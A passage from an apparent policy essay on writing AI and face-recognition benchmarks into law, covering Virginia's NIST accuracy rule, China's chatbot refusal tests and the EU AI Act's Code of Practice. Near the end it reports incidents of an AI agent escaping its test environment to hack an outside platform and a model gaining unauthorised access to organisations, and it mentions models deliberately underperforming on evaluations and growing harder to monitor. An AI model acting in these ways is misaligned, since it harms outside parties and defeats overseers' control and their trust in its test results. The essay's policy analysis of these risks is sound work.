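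Different sets of images also produce fairly similar rankings. In Biometric Update's *Entrust face biometrics show major gains in NIST FRTE* (2026), one algorithm ranked between 131st and 181st across four sets. An algorithm from the US company ROC ranked between 4th and 14th, according to Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm*. The test covers more than 350 algorithms, so these changes are much smaller than those between many AI safety benchmarks. Two algorithms can't establish a pattern for the whole table, but they suggest that choosing the wrong set of images would do less damage than choosing the wrong refusal benchmark.

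### How the threshold and the images change the verdict

The phrase "98 percent true positives" still leaves much of the test unspecified. In one-to-one verification, an algorithm compares two photographs and produces a similarity score. The owner of the system chooses a threshold *T*, and the system declares a match if the score is *T* or higher. Two error rates follow from that choice:

- The false non-match rate, FNMR(*T*), is the share of same-person pairs that score below *T*.
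- The false match rate, FMR(*T*), is the share of different-person pairs that score *T* or higher.

The true-positive rate at threshold *T* is 1 − FNMR(*T*), where FNMR is the false non-match rate, so Virginia's rule allowed an FNMR of up to 0.02. Raising the threshold reduces false matches but makes the system miss more true ones. Virginia's legislature limited misses but not false matches. Read literally, the 98 percent condition would allow a program that declared every pair of photographs a match, since its true-positive rate would be 100 percent.

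NIST fixes the false match rate before it compares algorithms. At NIST's default rate of one false match per million comparisons, an algorithm from the company Iris ID missed 1.08 percent of matches among border photographs, Biometric Update reports. Its true-positive rate was therefore 98.92 percent, which clears Virginia's mark of 98 percent but would fail a mark of 99. A stricter false match rate could push it below 98. NIST has not always used the same rate for every set of photographs. Biometric Update's 2020 article *Deep Glint and VisionLabs lead latest NIST biometric facial verification report* gives results at one false match per million for visa photographs and one per 100,000 for mugshots. A law that named only the percentage would have applied a stricter test to the visa photographs than to the mugshots.

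Police usually search a database to identify an unknown person in a photograph, a task called one-to-many identification. NIST reports accuracy on this task in two ways. For automatic identification, the system returns only candidates whose scores exceed a threshold. For investigations, the threshold is zero and the system returns a ranked list for a person to review. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) found that for at least 5 percent of images, the right face often ranked first but scored too low to distinguish it from a false match. An algorithm could therefore exceed 98 percent when NIST counted how often the right face ranked first, but fall below 98 percent when NIST also required its score to exceed the threshold.

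Scores also depend on the images used. ID Tech Wire's *NIST's Latest FRTE Report Shows State of the Art* reports that an algorithm from the Chinese company SenseTime missed 0.10 percent of searches when false alarms were limited to one search in 1,000. With faces turned well away from the camera, it succeeded 95 percent of the time. The first result would meet Virginia's accuracy condition, but the second would not. The second may be closer to what police need, because suspects rarely face the camera. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2020) warns that its low error rates come mostly from excellent mugshots of cooperative people, taken with an attendant present, and that accuracy falls on webcam and "wild" images.

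Virginia's legislature required a facial recognition algorithm to pass on only one relevant test set. *Virginia’s Facial Recognition Technology Bill Gives Local Law Enforcement Too Much Leeway*, a 2022 article in a Georgetown law review, listed this among the law's shortcomings. A vendor could have chosen the set on which its algorithm did best, which naming the test should prevent. The Virginia Department of General Services largely fixed the problem with a stricter rule. By June 2025, every algorithm on its approved list had reached 98 percent on at least five of NIST's one-to-one sets or three of its one-to-many sets. For searches, the department counted a success whenever the right person ranked first, with no minimum match score.

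The 98 percent figure doesn't reflect the consequences of that choice. Suppose police run 1,000 searches and 300 of the people they are looking for are in the database. An algorithm with a 98 percent success rate puts the right person first 294 times. With no minimum score, it puts the wrong person first in the other 706 searches. Virginia's other safeguards made this less dangerous. Police could not use a match to establish probable cause for a warrant, and the state's model policy had to include confirmation by a second examiner. The same pass mark would be far too weak for a system that opened doors or triggered arrests automatically.

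One-to-one results can't replace search results either. If a system makes one false match per million comparisons, a search of 12 million photographs at the same threshold would produce about 12 false matches, assuming the comparisons are independent. Yet the department's rule let a vendor qualify on one-to-one results alone. Virginia State Police's *2022 Facial Recognition Technology Annual Report* (2024) also linked to the one-to-one results as evidence of quality, although the agency's system was for identifying people.

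The legislature's second condition, "minimal performance variations" across demographic groups, raises the same problem. Grother shows false match rates for one algorithm, from the company Innovatrics, at a single threshold. It falsely matched about one in 24,000 pairs of men aged 20 to 35 born in Poland and one in 1,550 pairs of men the same age born in Ghana, more than fifteen times the rate. The true-positive rate doesn't measure false matches. An official who compared misses across groups might find the variation minimal, while one who compared false matches would not, and the code didn't specify which to compare.

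Grother lists absolute and relative performance among the benchmarks' purposes, followed by "! Certification" and "! Procurement". In programming, an exclamation mark before a term means "not", so he appears to be warning against the two uses that Virginia made of the test. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* similarly concludes that no single test gives a "dispositive answer" on how well these systems perform. A legislature can still set a legal pass mark, but it has to specify which images, which task and how many false matches to allow, because the benchmark leaves these out.

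### What happened in practice

Virginia provides little evidence on whether the rule improved policing. The Virginia Department of Criminal Justice Services' *Use of Facial Recognition Technology by Virginia Law Enforcement Agencies* (2025) found that no police department had reported using face recognition in 2023 or 2024. But in the state department's survey of local and campus police, three of the 154 agencies that gave usable responses disclosed some use. Two had withheld reports because of ongoing investigations, and the third did not know it had to report.

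The accuracy rule doesn't seem to have been the obstacle. Among the departments that had never considered the technology, the most common reasons were a lack of money (67) and never having thought about it (57). Only eight answers mentioned difficulty with the state's policy or reporting requirements. The department had no usage data, so it made no recommendations on demographic differences, although the legislature had asked for them.

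The State Police had a system but reported no searches and stopped using it in March 2024. Routine maintenance created another difficulty, because it updated the algorithm automatically, while NIST tests a specific version. The Department of General Services therefore told police to confirm with the vendor that the version in use was the one that had met the mark. Developers update AI models in a similar way. A benchmark result for one version is weak evidence about the next, so the law would need to require a new test.

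As of March 2026, the code listed no amendment to the State Police provision since its enactment. The Virginia Commonwealth's Attorneys' Services Council listed no renewal among the year's new acts, so the act expired in July and the Code of Virginia again contains the 2021 ban for campus police. The expiry removed the permission to use the technology along with the test, so letting the act lapse was a much larger decision than dropping a benchmark. An expiry date is still often a sensible protection against an outdated test, because it forces the legislature to revisit the subject.

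### China fixes the numbers and leaves the questions open

China's security requirements for generative AI set precise pass marks but no common set of questions. The national cybersecurity standards committee issued them in February 2024 as a technical document, TC260-003. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, took effect on November 1, 2025, and kept the approach and the main figures. A company that offers the public a chatbot capable of influencing opinion has a separate duty to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities. The two documents have practical force because they explain how to do that assessment.

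| What the company tests | Minimum size of question bank | Minimum sample | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether answers are acceptable | 2,000 | 1,000 | at least 90% acceptable |
| Questions the model should refuse | 500 | 300 | at least 95% refused |
| Questions the model should answer | 500 | 300 | at most 5% refused |

The first bank must cover 31 risks, including content that violates "core socialist values", discrimination, commercial violations and infringements of other people's rights. Each of the 17 risks in the political and discrimination categories needs at least 50 questions, and each of the others needs at least 20. Reviewers also examine at least 4,000 items of training data by hand, and at least 96 percent must be acceptable.

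The two refusal tests work well together because a model that refused everything would pass the test in the second row of the table but fail the one in the third. The questions that a model should answer must also cover sensitive topics, including China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't fill the question bank with uncontroversial questions.

But the company writes the questions, and it may run the assessment itself or hire somebody else to. One company might ask its model directly for instructions to make a weapon, while another disguises the request as fiction or spreads it over several messages. If both report that their models refused 96 percent of the questions, the second model is probably much safer, even though the matching scores suggest that the companies were held to the same standard.

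Sampling adds a smaller problem. Suppose a model would give acceptable answers to 89 percent of all possible questions of the required kind. It would still reach 90 percent by chance on a random sample of 1,000 questions about 17 percent of the time. If the company could draw three separate samples and report the best, its chance would rise to more than 40 percent. A bigger sample or a limit on retests would solve this, but neither would make an easy question bank harder.

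There are good reasons to leave the questions open, since companies can replace them as users discover new ways round a model's safeguards, and developers have no single public list to train on. China still keeps some advantages of a precise rule, because a company knows how much testing it must do and an official can check the percentages quickly. But it gives up comparability and therefore much of the protection against shopping. In Virginia, by contrast, NIST controlled the images and ran the test, but the legislature did not specify which image set to use. A pass mark fixes the difficulty of a requirement only if the questions, scoring and test conditions are also fixed.

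### When the named test ages, changes or disappears

A common objection to naming a test is that AI models will soon outgrow it. Face recognition has improved in this way. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon, taken about five years apart, that two algorithms from 2014 failed to match. Algorithms from 2024 and 2025 found strong matches. The Iris ID algorithm that cleared 98 percent on border photographs ranked 112th, so more than a hundred others also cleared it.

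Saturation can be a success for a minimum requirement. A brake test that every new car passes still keeps bad brakes off the road, and Virginia wanted competent algorithms rather than a ranking. Saturation is more damaging when a public buyer uses the score to pick a winner, because the remaining differences may be noise. It also damages rules triggered by high scores, such as a law that imposed extra duties on any model scoring above a fixed mark for dangerous knowledge. Ordinary progress would eventually bring almost every model under those duties, including many that no longer stood out, and the legislature would need a new mark even if the test still worked perfectly.

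Revision is a subtler problem because a test can keep its name while its content changes. NIST's *FRVT 1:N Report* (2021) added two sets of images and removed unsuitable photographs from its data, which lowered the miss rates of all algorithms. An algorithm just below a legal pass mark could have reached it without any change to its software or the law. NIST was right to remove the bad photographs, because keeping them for legal continuity would have made the test worse.

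A benchmark can also become unusable when a service it depends on closes. RealToxicityPrompts, a benchmark for toxic language, gives models the beginnings of sentences to continue and scores the results with Google's Perspective API, an online service. *The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) describes the service as "soon-to-be terminated" and the benchmark as an accepted standard for classifying toxicity. The prompts will remain after the closure, but nobody will be able to score new models in the same way. If a law set a maximum score on this benchmark, companies would be unable to show that new models complied.

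Legislators can prepare for a named test becoming unavailable. They could refuse to name any test that depends on a service outside public control, or require a public body to hold a working copy of the questions, the scoring software and any model that does the grading. They could also state what happens if the test is lost, for example by keeping existing approvals valid for a year while a regulator chooses a replacement. The cost of these precautions belongs in Kaplow's calculation of what the rule costs to write.

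The most serious objection is that the legislature may choose the wrong test. A law that named BBQ accuracy as its measure of bias, for example, would mostly reward general reasoning. Specifying the test more precisely would not help, because every company would still be trying to improve the wrong score.

Defenders of named tests can reply that leaving the test open doesn't prevent a bad choice. A regulator or company might choose BBQ anyway, with less public debate and without explaining how it decided. When the statute names the test, researchers can criticise it, companies can show what it gets wrong and voters know who is responsible. This reply is good if the legislature corrects its mistakes, but weak if a correction takes five years and the test begins to mislead after one. It is weaker still where nobody has validated a test, because the legislature would be choosing without the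 information that makes a precise rule worthwhile.

### Static and dynamic references

A static reference protects companies from sudden changes and keeps lawmaking with the legislature, but it also preserves old mistakes. US fuel-economy law, for example, still ties the official figures for cars to test procedures from the 1970s. A static reference without an expiry date or a duty to review it is particularly risky for AI, where a benchmark may lose its value within a year or two.

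A dynamic reference avoids this but gives power to whoever maintains the test. Courts in some US states have struck down laws that adopted a private body's future standards in advance, reasoning that a legislature can't hand over its power in this way. Branford and Kraft describe how OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark built by Epoch AI, and how both kept the arrangement secret until OpenAI released its o3 model. FrontierMath had no legal force, but under a dynamic reference a company could be paying for the rule it had to meet.

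Virginia's law combined the two approaches, perhaps unintentionally. The law fixed the name of the test and the 98 percent pass mark, but NIST could change the images, and its annual results determined whether vendors still complied. According to Neurotechnology, the Face Recognition Technology Evaluation replaced the earlier test of verification algorithms in July 2023, but the statute still required the Face Recognition Vendor Test. Virginia's purchasing office evidently accepted results from the new test, because its 2025 list included idemia-011, an algorithm that Grother dates to 2024. That was sensible, but a rejected vendor could have asked a court whether the statute allowed it.

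Even a well-run public test is not always available. NIST suspended its face recognition programme in August 2025 to upgrade its computers and add new datasets, and planned to reopen on September 8, according to Biometric Update's *NIST face, iris biometric tests on hold for system upgrade* (2025). A few weeks' delay would rarely matter for an annual requirement. But if a law barred an AI model from sale until it had a current result, the same delay could hold up every new release, including one that fixed a safety problem.

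A legislature can reduce the conflict between obsolescence and delegation by fixing the first version and letting a public regulator adopt later ones after consultation. Each reference remains static, so companies always know which version applies, but an update doesn't need a new statute. The regulator should run the old and new versions on the same models before it switches, because an unchanged pass mark may be easier or harder to reach on the new test. Educational testers handle this with linear equating. If the old test has mean *m*₁, standard deviation *s*₁ and pass mark *p*₁, the equivalent mark on the new test is

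*p*₂ = *m*₂ + (*s*₂/*s*₁)(*p*₁ − *m*₁).

Suppose models average 90 on the old test, with a standard deviation of 4, and 80 on the new one, with a standard deviation of 6. The old pass mark of 92 is half a standard deviation above the mean, so the equivalent mark on the new test is 83, and roughly the same share of models passes.

Equating can't make two different tests measure the same thing. If half the models pass each version but the scores correlate at only 0.5, a third of the models change between pass and fail when the regulator switches. The regulator is then redefining the property rather than updating a test, which is a strong argument for sending the decision back to the legislature.

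## The case for naming the property and leaving the test open

A legislature that doesn't trust any single test can write only the property into law and leave the choice of test for later. The EU did this for the most capable AI models. Its AI Act of 2024 requires their developers to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as the risk that a model helps someone build a biological weapon. The Act names no benchmark for this purpose and sets no pass mark.

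Most of the detail is in the Code, which dates from July 2025 and is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google, Mistral and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Providers that don't sign must still comply with the Act and demonstrate their compliance in another way.

### Why the Code's authors left the test open

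Samwald, Bengio and colleagues make the argument for an open test in the safety chapter of *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. The chairs and vice-chairs who led the drafting describe themselves as independent experts in a statement on the website of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk. In the chapter, Samwald and colleagues call finding the best ways to make these models safe "an evolving challenge". They ask readers to interpret its provisions by their purpose, because AI is developing too quickly for a literal reading to stay useful. They also welcome new methods that achieve the same safety more efficiently.

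The Code requires evaluations that are "at least state-of-the-art" instead of naming a test. Its glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, beyond the best practice that providers accept among themselves. The duty therefore becomes stricter as research improves, without anybody amending the text. This works like a dynamic reference, except that no single organisation maintains the test. That prevents a benchmark owner from changing the law by editing its questions, but it also means that nobody can look up which test is state of the art on a given day.

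The state of testing in 2025 supports naming the property and leaving the test open. The six well-known benchmarks in *Bench-2-CoP* had no questions on evading human oversight or automating AI research, so a law that named them would have missed some of the main risks. Kaplow's economic analysis also supports this choice, since a precise rule for so few providers might never repay the cost of writing it.

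The drafters had included numerical performance indicators earlier, but they dropped them in the third draft, in March 2025, and didn't restore them in the final version. This spared providers from having to meet figures with little scientific basis, but it also removed numbers that an official could have checked.

### What the AI Act itself specifies

Article 51 determines which models have the extra duties. According to the European Commission's *Article 51* page, a general-purpose model carries systemic risk if it has "high impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The threshold therefore rises as those models improve. "Indicators and benchmarks" can help establish whether a model meets it, but the article doesn't specify which benchmarks to use or how to compare two models that each lead on some of them.

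A simpler number does most of the work. The Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common estimate of training computation is

6 × *N* × *D*,

where *N* is the number of parameters (the values that a model learns) and *D* is the number of tokens in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens would need about 9 × 10²⁴ operations, just below the threshold. With 17 trillion tokens, it would need 1.02 × 10²⁵ and fall under the presumption. A provider can do this calculation before training begins, and it doesn't matter which safety benchmarks agree. But the two models in the example would probably be almost equally capable.

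The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after a warning from a scientific panel. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include the model's size, its training data and computation, its kinds of input and output, its results on benchmarks and other evaluations, and its number of users. A model is presumed to have a high impact on the EU market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. The annex gives no weights, so officials may decide that one benchmark matters more than another or that wide use outweighs both. An expert proposal for a weighted capability score would replace some of that judgement with a formula.

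Flexible provisions can also become outdated. Article 51 requires the Commission to change the threshold and add benchmarks when technology makes this necessary, without a new statute. In July 2025, Bertuzzi reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* that France and Germany wanted a higher threshold to ease the burden on local companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and one of the Code's chairs, supported revising the threshold and adding a way for providers to rebut the presumption. Article 52 already lets a provider argue that its model is an exception, but it must make that case to the Commission one model at a time.

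*EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, February 2026) described an internal Commission note that prioritized the threshold review over work on the criteria for systemic risk. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission still hadn't committed to an update, although observers expected tens of models to cross the threshold within months. The consolidated text of July 27, 2026 still sets the threshold at 10²⁵. The power to update a rule keeps it current only if somebody uses it, and here governments disagreed about both the science and the burden on their own companies.

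### Accuracy and the missing standards

The Act takes a similar approach to high-risk AI systems, a separate category that includes hiring tools. Article 15 requires "an appropriate level of accuracy", and providers must state that level and the metric used to measure it in the instructions for use. Under Article 9, they must also test against metrics and thresholds they defined beforehand, which makes it harder to run several tests and keep the best result.

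Declaring a metric doesn't make products comparable. Suppose one company reports that its hiring tool agrees with experienced recruiters 92 percent of the time, while another reports that its tool correctly predicts whether a new employee will stay for a year 75 percent of the time. An employer can't tell from these figures which tool is more accurate, and the second might score higher if both companies used the same test.

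Harmonised standards are supposed to fill this gap. The legislature states the aim, a standards body supplies the test, and a provider who follows the standard gets a presumption of conformity. For AI, the standards came late. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

The first harmonised AI standard appeared only in October 2026, and it covers quality management. Such a standard can guide how a company organises its testing, but it doesn't set how accurate a hiring tool must be. Partly because the standards were missing, the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring, and until August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. An open legal test can therefore leave people without protection while experts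 work out what it means. A named benchmark could have applied sooner, but it might have been the wrong one.

The European Parliament notes that the Commission hadn't requested a standard for general-purpose models by October 2026. The Commission refers providers to the Code instead. Following the Code helps them demonstrate compliance, but it gives no presumption of conformity and, by the Code's own terms, isn't conclusive evidence of compliance. The Commission could therefore find that a provider had broken the Act even if the provider had done everything in the Code.

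### What counts as a rigorous evaluation

Measure 3.2 of the Code requires providers to evaluate each systemic risk with methods suited to the model. These may include benchmarks, attempts by experts to break the safeguards, and studies of how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Providers must also do open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour, so running only a fixed list of questions, however good, wouldn't satisfy the measure.

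Appendix 3 sets three conditions for rigour. Samwald and colleagues define them in terms of the quality of the evidence:

- Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as science allows in the test setting. A provider can support it with large samples, repeated runs and checks that the test questions weren't in the training data.
- External validity means that a result is a reasonable guide to what the model does outside the test. A provider can support it by recording how the test differs from real use.
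- Reproducibility means that other researchers can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

These conditions would exclude many bad tests. A benchmark with 32 questions and a reliability of 0.11 would probably fail the first, and R-Judge's F1 score, which favoured a program that labelled everything unsafe, should fail it too. BBQ accuracy is reproducible, but a provider would struggle to show that it predicts biased behaviour in real use, because it mostly tracks reasoning.

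Convergent validity isn't among the three conditions, and nothing in Appendix 3 expressly requires a provider to check whether two evaluations of the same risk agree. Two sound evaluations can meet all three conditions and still disagree, for example because one tests what a model knows about viruses and the other tests whether it can guide a beginner through laboratory work.

Other parts of the appendix reduce disagreement that comes from weak testing. Evaluators must try to bring out the model's full abilities, at least match the skill of the people likely to misuse it, and guard against the model deliberately underperforming. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations and says evaluators should have access, where appropriate, to a version with the fewest safeguards. On WMDP, for example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 looked less knowledgeable because it refused most of the questions.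 A version that didn't refuse would have let the evaluators measure its knowledge.

Providers must normally also bring in independent external evaluators. A provider that can't find qualified ones after a proper search, such as a public call open for 20 business days, is exempt but must allow for the extra uncertainty. According to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, who counts as qualified and independent is still under discussion, and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, held a workshop on the subject.

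### How providers set their own pass marks

The Code leaves both the test and the pass mark to providers. Under Measure 4.1, each provider defines "systemic risk tiers", which are measurable levels of dangerous capability, and explains how it will use them to decide whether a risk is acceptable. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. The provider must also add a safety margin to allow for weak testing, later improvements to the model and the possibility that people may get around safeguards.

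The Code gives no figure for the margin, though its size can decide the result. Suppose two providers both set a tier at 60 percent on the same set of laboratory-planning tasks, and both of their models score 52 percent with a standard error of 3 points. Both providers add two standard errors to get 58. The first thinks better prompting could add 1 point, and the second thinks it could add 5. The first model ends at 59 and stays below the tier, while the second ends at 63 and reaches it. Both providers have allowed for uncertainty, as the Code requires, but only the second has to treat its model as more dangerous.

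Providers may also define their tiers differently. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, a report from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds that biological risk evaluations are hard to compare because providers use different methods, baselines and reporting formats. If one company reports that its model is below "high" risk and another reports that its model has reached "level 3", the AI Office can't tell from these labels which model is safer.

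### When a provider's evaluations conflict

Suppose a provider runs two evaluations of biological risk. Its model scores well below the tier on a benchmark of expert questions. In a study with human users, the result is above the tier because beginners with access to the model plan an experiment much better than those without it. The Code has many rules about what the provider must record but few about what it must conclude from these results.

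| Question | Answer in the Code |
|---|---|
| May the provider ignore the worse result? | No. Its decision must take all the information gathered into account (Measure 4.1). |
| Must the AI Office receive both results? | Yes, with details of the methods and at least five random samples from each relevant evaluation (Measure 7.3). |
| Must the provider justify a release? | Yes, and it must describe foreseeable conditions under which the justification would fail (Measure 7.2). |
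| Which result prevails? | No rule |
| Must the provider run a third test to settle the matter? | No express duty |
| Do external evaluators overrule the provider's own team? | No, but the provider must explain whether and how it used their findings (Measure 7.2). |

The provider has to resolve the conflict because Measure 3.4 requires it to estimate the probability and severity of harm for each risk. It may express the estimate as a number, a range or a label such as "moderate". It could take the worse result, average the two, or decide that the human study was more realistic and largely disregard the benchmark. The Code would accept any of these if the provider could justify it as appropriate.

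The precautionary principle in the Code's recitals favours caution where the science is incomplete, and a provider that always chose the more reassuring result would have trouble defending itself. But a recital only guides how a rule is read, so if two companies had the same pair of results, one might release its model and the other hold its model back, and both might be following the Code.

The duty to hand over all relevant results is still a substantial protection. A provider that runs nine tests can't submit only the best result, because the AI Office should see the other eight too. Measure 7.6 also requires the provider to update the report if new research materially undermines an evaluation's external validity, so the provider can't keep relying on a test that researchers have shown to be misleading. The protection is weaker than it could be because the provider decides which tests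 to run and makes the first judgement about which results are relevant.

Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers also decide what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and that they are not required to disclose these as decisions. She proposes a public taxonomy of such choices. The Code goes some way towards this by requiring providers to track key decisions in their risk assessment and supply them to the AI Office on request. But the public sees only summaries, and a provider that stopped after one reassuring test might have no conflicting results to report.

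### A security exemption without a test

In two places, the Code makes a duty depend directly on a comparison between models. The first is Commitment 6, which requires providers to protect their models against theft and unauthorised access. A model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anybody can download, presumably because a thief would gain little from stealing a model worse than one already available for free.

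The Code names no test for "inferior". Suppose a provider's model and two downloadable models have these scores for dangerous capability:

| Model | Cyberattack tasks | Biology tasks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider's model | 60 | 40 | 50 |
| Open model A | 70 | 35 | 52.5 |
| Open model B | 55 | 42 | 48.5 |

By average score, the provider's model is inferior to open model A and therefore exempt. If "inferior" means worse at everything, it isn't exempt, because it beats A at biology and B at cyberattacks. The provider might also argue that its model adds nothing, since thieves could download A for cyberattacks and B for biology. That argument fits the exemption's apparent purpose fairly well, but the wording "at least one model" doesn't seem to allow it.

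Capability benchmarks usually agree more than safety benchmarks, so many cases will be easy. A small model that trails a leading open one on every test is exempt whichever tests count. Hard cases arise among models of similar strength, where specialisation matters and the security duties are expensive. The exemption also covers more models each time a company releases a stronger open one, without a regulator deciding anything. That is sensible if the released model makes stealing the weaker ones pointless, but a misleading benchmark could remove protection from a model worth stealing.

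### The "similarly safe or safer" test

The second comparison, in Appendix 2.2, lets a provider treat a new model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model if, among other conditions, its scores on relevant benchmarks are "all lower than or equal to" the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". The benchmarks must be light, meaning they require few resources to run, and at least state-of-the-art. The provider must also foresee no materially different way for the risk to arise and know of no other difference that would materially increase it.

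If a model qualifies for a given risk, its provider doesn't have to get independent external evaluations of that risk or give outside evaluators free access for that risk after release. If the model qualifies for every risk, the provider can also skip the six-monthly report. The Code has good reason to offer this relief, because repeating every expensive evaluation for a slightly changed model would waste effort that could go to more dangerous models.

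The word "all" makes the test strict, and measurement error makes it partly a lottery. Suppose a new model and the reference model are equally capable, and a provider compares them on *k* benchmarks with independent, normally distributed errors. On any one benchmark, the new model has an even chance of scoring higher. If the provider allows the new model to score higher by up to *m* standard errors of the difference, the probability that it qualifies is

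Φ(*m*)ᵏ,

where Φ(*m*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *m*. For a new model that is really better by *d* standard errors on every benchmark, the probability is Φ(*m* − *d*)ᵏ. With five benchmarks, this gives:

| Margin allowed | Equally capable model qualifies | Model one standard error more capable qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 0.01% |
| One standard error of the difference | 42% | 3% |
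| Two standard errors of the difference | 89% | 42% |

With no margin, an identical copy of the reference model would usually fail. With a margin of two standard errors, most equally capable models qualify, but so do 42 percent of models that are one standard error more capable on all five benchmarks. No choice of margin avoids both mistakes. The figures are less extreme if errors on different benchmarks tend to go in the same direction, but the trade-off remains.

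Two standard errors can also be a large difference. If both models score about 70 percent on a benchmark with 400 questions, each score has a standard error of 2.3 points, and the difference between them has a standard error of 3.2 points. A margin of two standard errors is about 6.5 points, which few people would call negligible. Reducing the margin to 1 point would take about 16,800 questions, and the benchmark would no longer be light. Comparing the models question by question would reduce the margin, because both tend to miss the same questions and some of the error cancels out.

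The appendix also requires "a sufficiently wide safety margin" for measurement errors. The negligible margin of error lets the new model score slightly higher than the reference, while the safety margin seems to require it to score lower. If a provider required the new model to score at least one standard error lower on all five benchmarks, an equally capable model would qualify only once in 10,000 attempts. Samwald and colleagues don't explain how to reconcile the two margins. The appendix allows providers to disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, which probably lets them avoid this absurd result.

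"Lower" makes sense only if a high score means danger, as it does on a test of hacking skill. On a refusal benchmark, a high score usually means a safer model, so a literal reading would count a model that refused fewer harmful requests as "similarly safe or safer". That reading is unlikely to succeed, given the reference to capabilities in the appendix's next sentence and the instruction to read the Code by its purpose. Still, a provider that wanted to include safety benchmarks would have to reverse their scores first, which the Code doesn't mention.

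The provider also selects the benchmarks. With a margin of one standard error, an equally capable model qualifies 71 percent of the time on two benchmarks and 18 percent of the time on ten, so the rule discourages thorough testing. Choosing the benchmarks after seeing the results would have an even greater effect. With no margin, a provider that ran ten benchmarks and could report any five would find five favourable ones 62 percent of the time, compared with 3 percent if it had to choose the five beforehand. The duty to report all relevant results should prevent this, but a provider that knows its model's weaknesses can still choose favourable benchmarks before testing.

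Small increases can add up too. A new model may become the reference for the next one if it has been through the full risk assessment and the AI Office has its report. If each of eight successive models scored 1 point higher than the last and every provider treated the increase as negligible, the eighth would score 8 points higher than the original. The requirement to have no other reasonable grounds for concern might eventually stop this, but comparing every model with the original would stop it more reliably.

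Named benchmarks would be more useful here than in the rest of the Code, because the question is only whether a model differs from an earlier one. The AI Office could publish a list of benchmarks, a margin in standard errors and a minimum number of questions, and replace them every year. Providers would lose some freedom, but the choice of tests in the main risk assessment would stay open.

### Enforcement since August 2026

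An open test depends heavily on the regulator, which has to judge whether a provider's evidence is good enough. The European Commission has had that power over general-purpose models since August 2, 2026. According to the Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, it can demand information and access to a model, require providers to reduce risks, order a recall and impose fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover. But the AI Office regards technical discussions with providers as its "first tool of choice".

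These discussions weaken one of the main objections to open tests, which is that companies learn what the law required only after an official has judged them. A provider can ask beforehand whether a human study would be better than a benchmark. But the answers aren't public, so a competitor may not learn from them, and a court deciding whether the Commission treated two providers equally would have less evidence.

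The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24. They went to more than 30 providers, according to *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026), from the Spanish technology site TIC's en la Web. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that providers of models with systemic risk had to answer extra questions about their duties to evaluate models and reduce risks. On September 11, a Commission spokesman said that the EU could restrict or recall models in extreme cases (KIberblick, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*, 2026).

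Incidents, more than test scores, have driven the most prominent information requests. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which summarises a Euronews report, describes two cases from the summer. In one, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In the other, an Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The AI Office found the companies' voluntary disclosures insufficient and asked the companies about security, external evaluation and how they monitor use. Legal experts disagree about whether the Act covers these incidents.

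According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked both companies for more information in November, including how they had changed their risk assessments. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor. An open standard helped here because the Commission could ask about a new kind of failure without first finding a benchmark for it.

The Commission's capacity to check the answers is a bigger concern. According to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026), the Commission's evaluation unit had 36 staff on the eve of enforcement, only slightly more than the number of providers that received requests. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and supporters including the computer scientist Stuart Russell warn that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves.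 They ask the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computation and evaluation results.

The AI Office can run its own evaluations, but these may add a third result to the two that already conflict. The Office's view would carry more weight in practice because the Office can act on it, and the provider could challenge a fine before the EU's Court of Justice. The judges would have to decide which evaluation was more convincing. The case would be expensive and the ruling would come late, though the ruling could give other providers guidance that the Code does not.

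### California and New York

Two US states have also left the test open, in laws that impose lighter duties and name no benchmark or pass mark. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework that explains how they set and assess thresholds for catastrophic capabilities. Before releasing a model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessment. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, similarly requires developers to publish safety frameworks and to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

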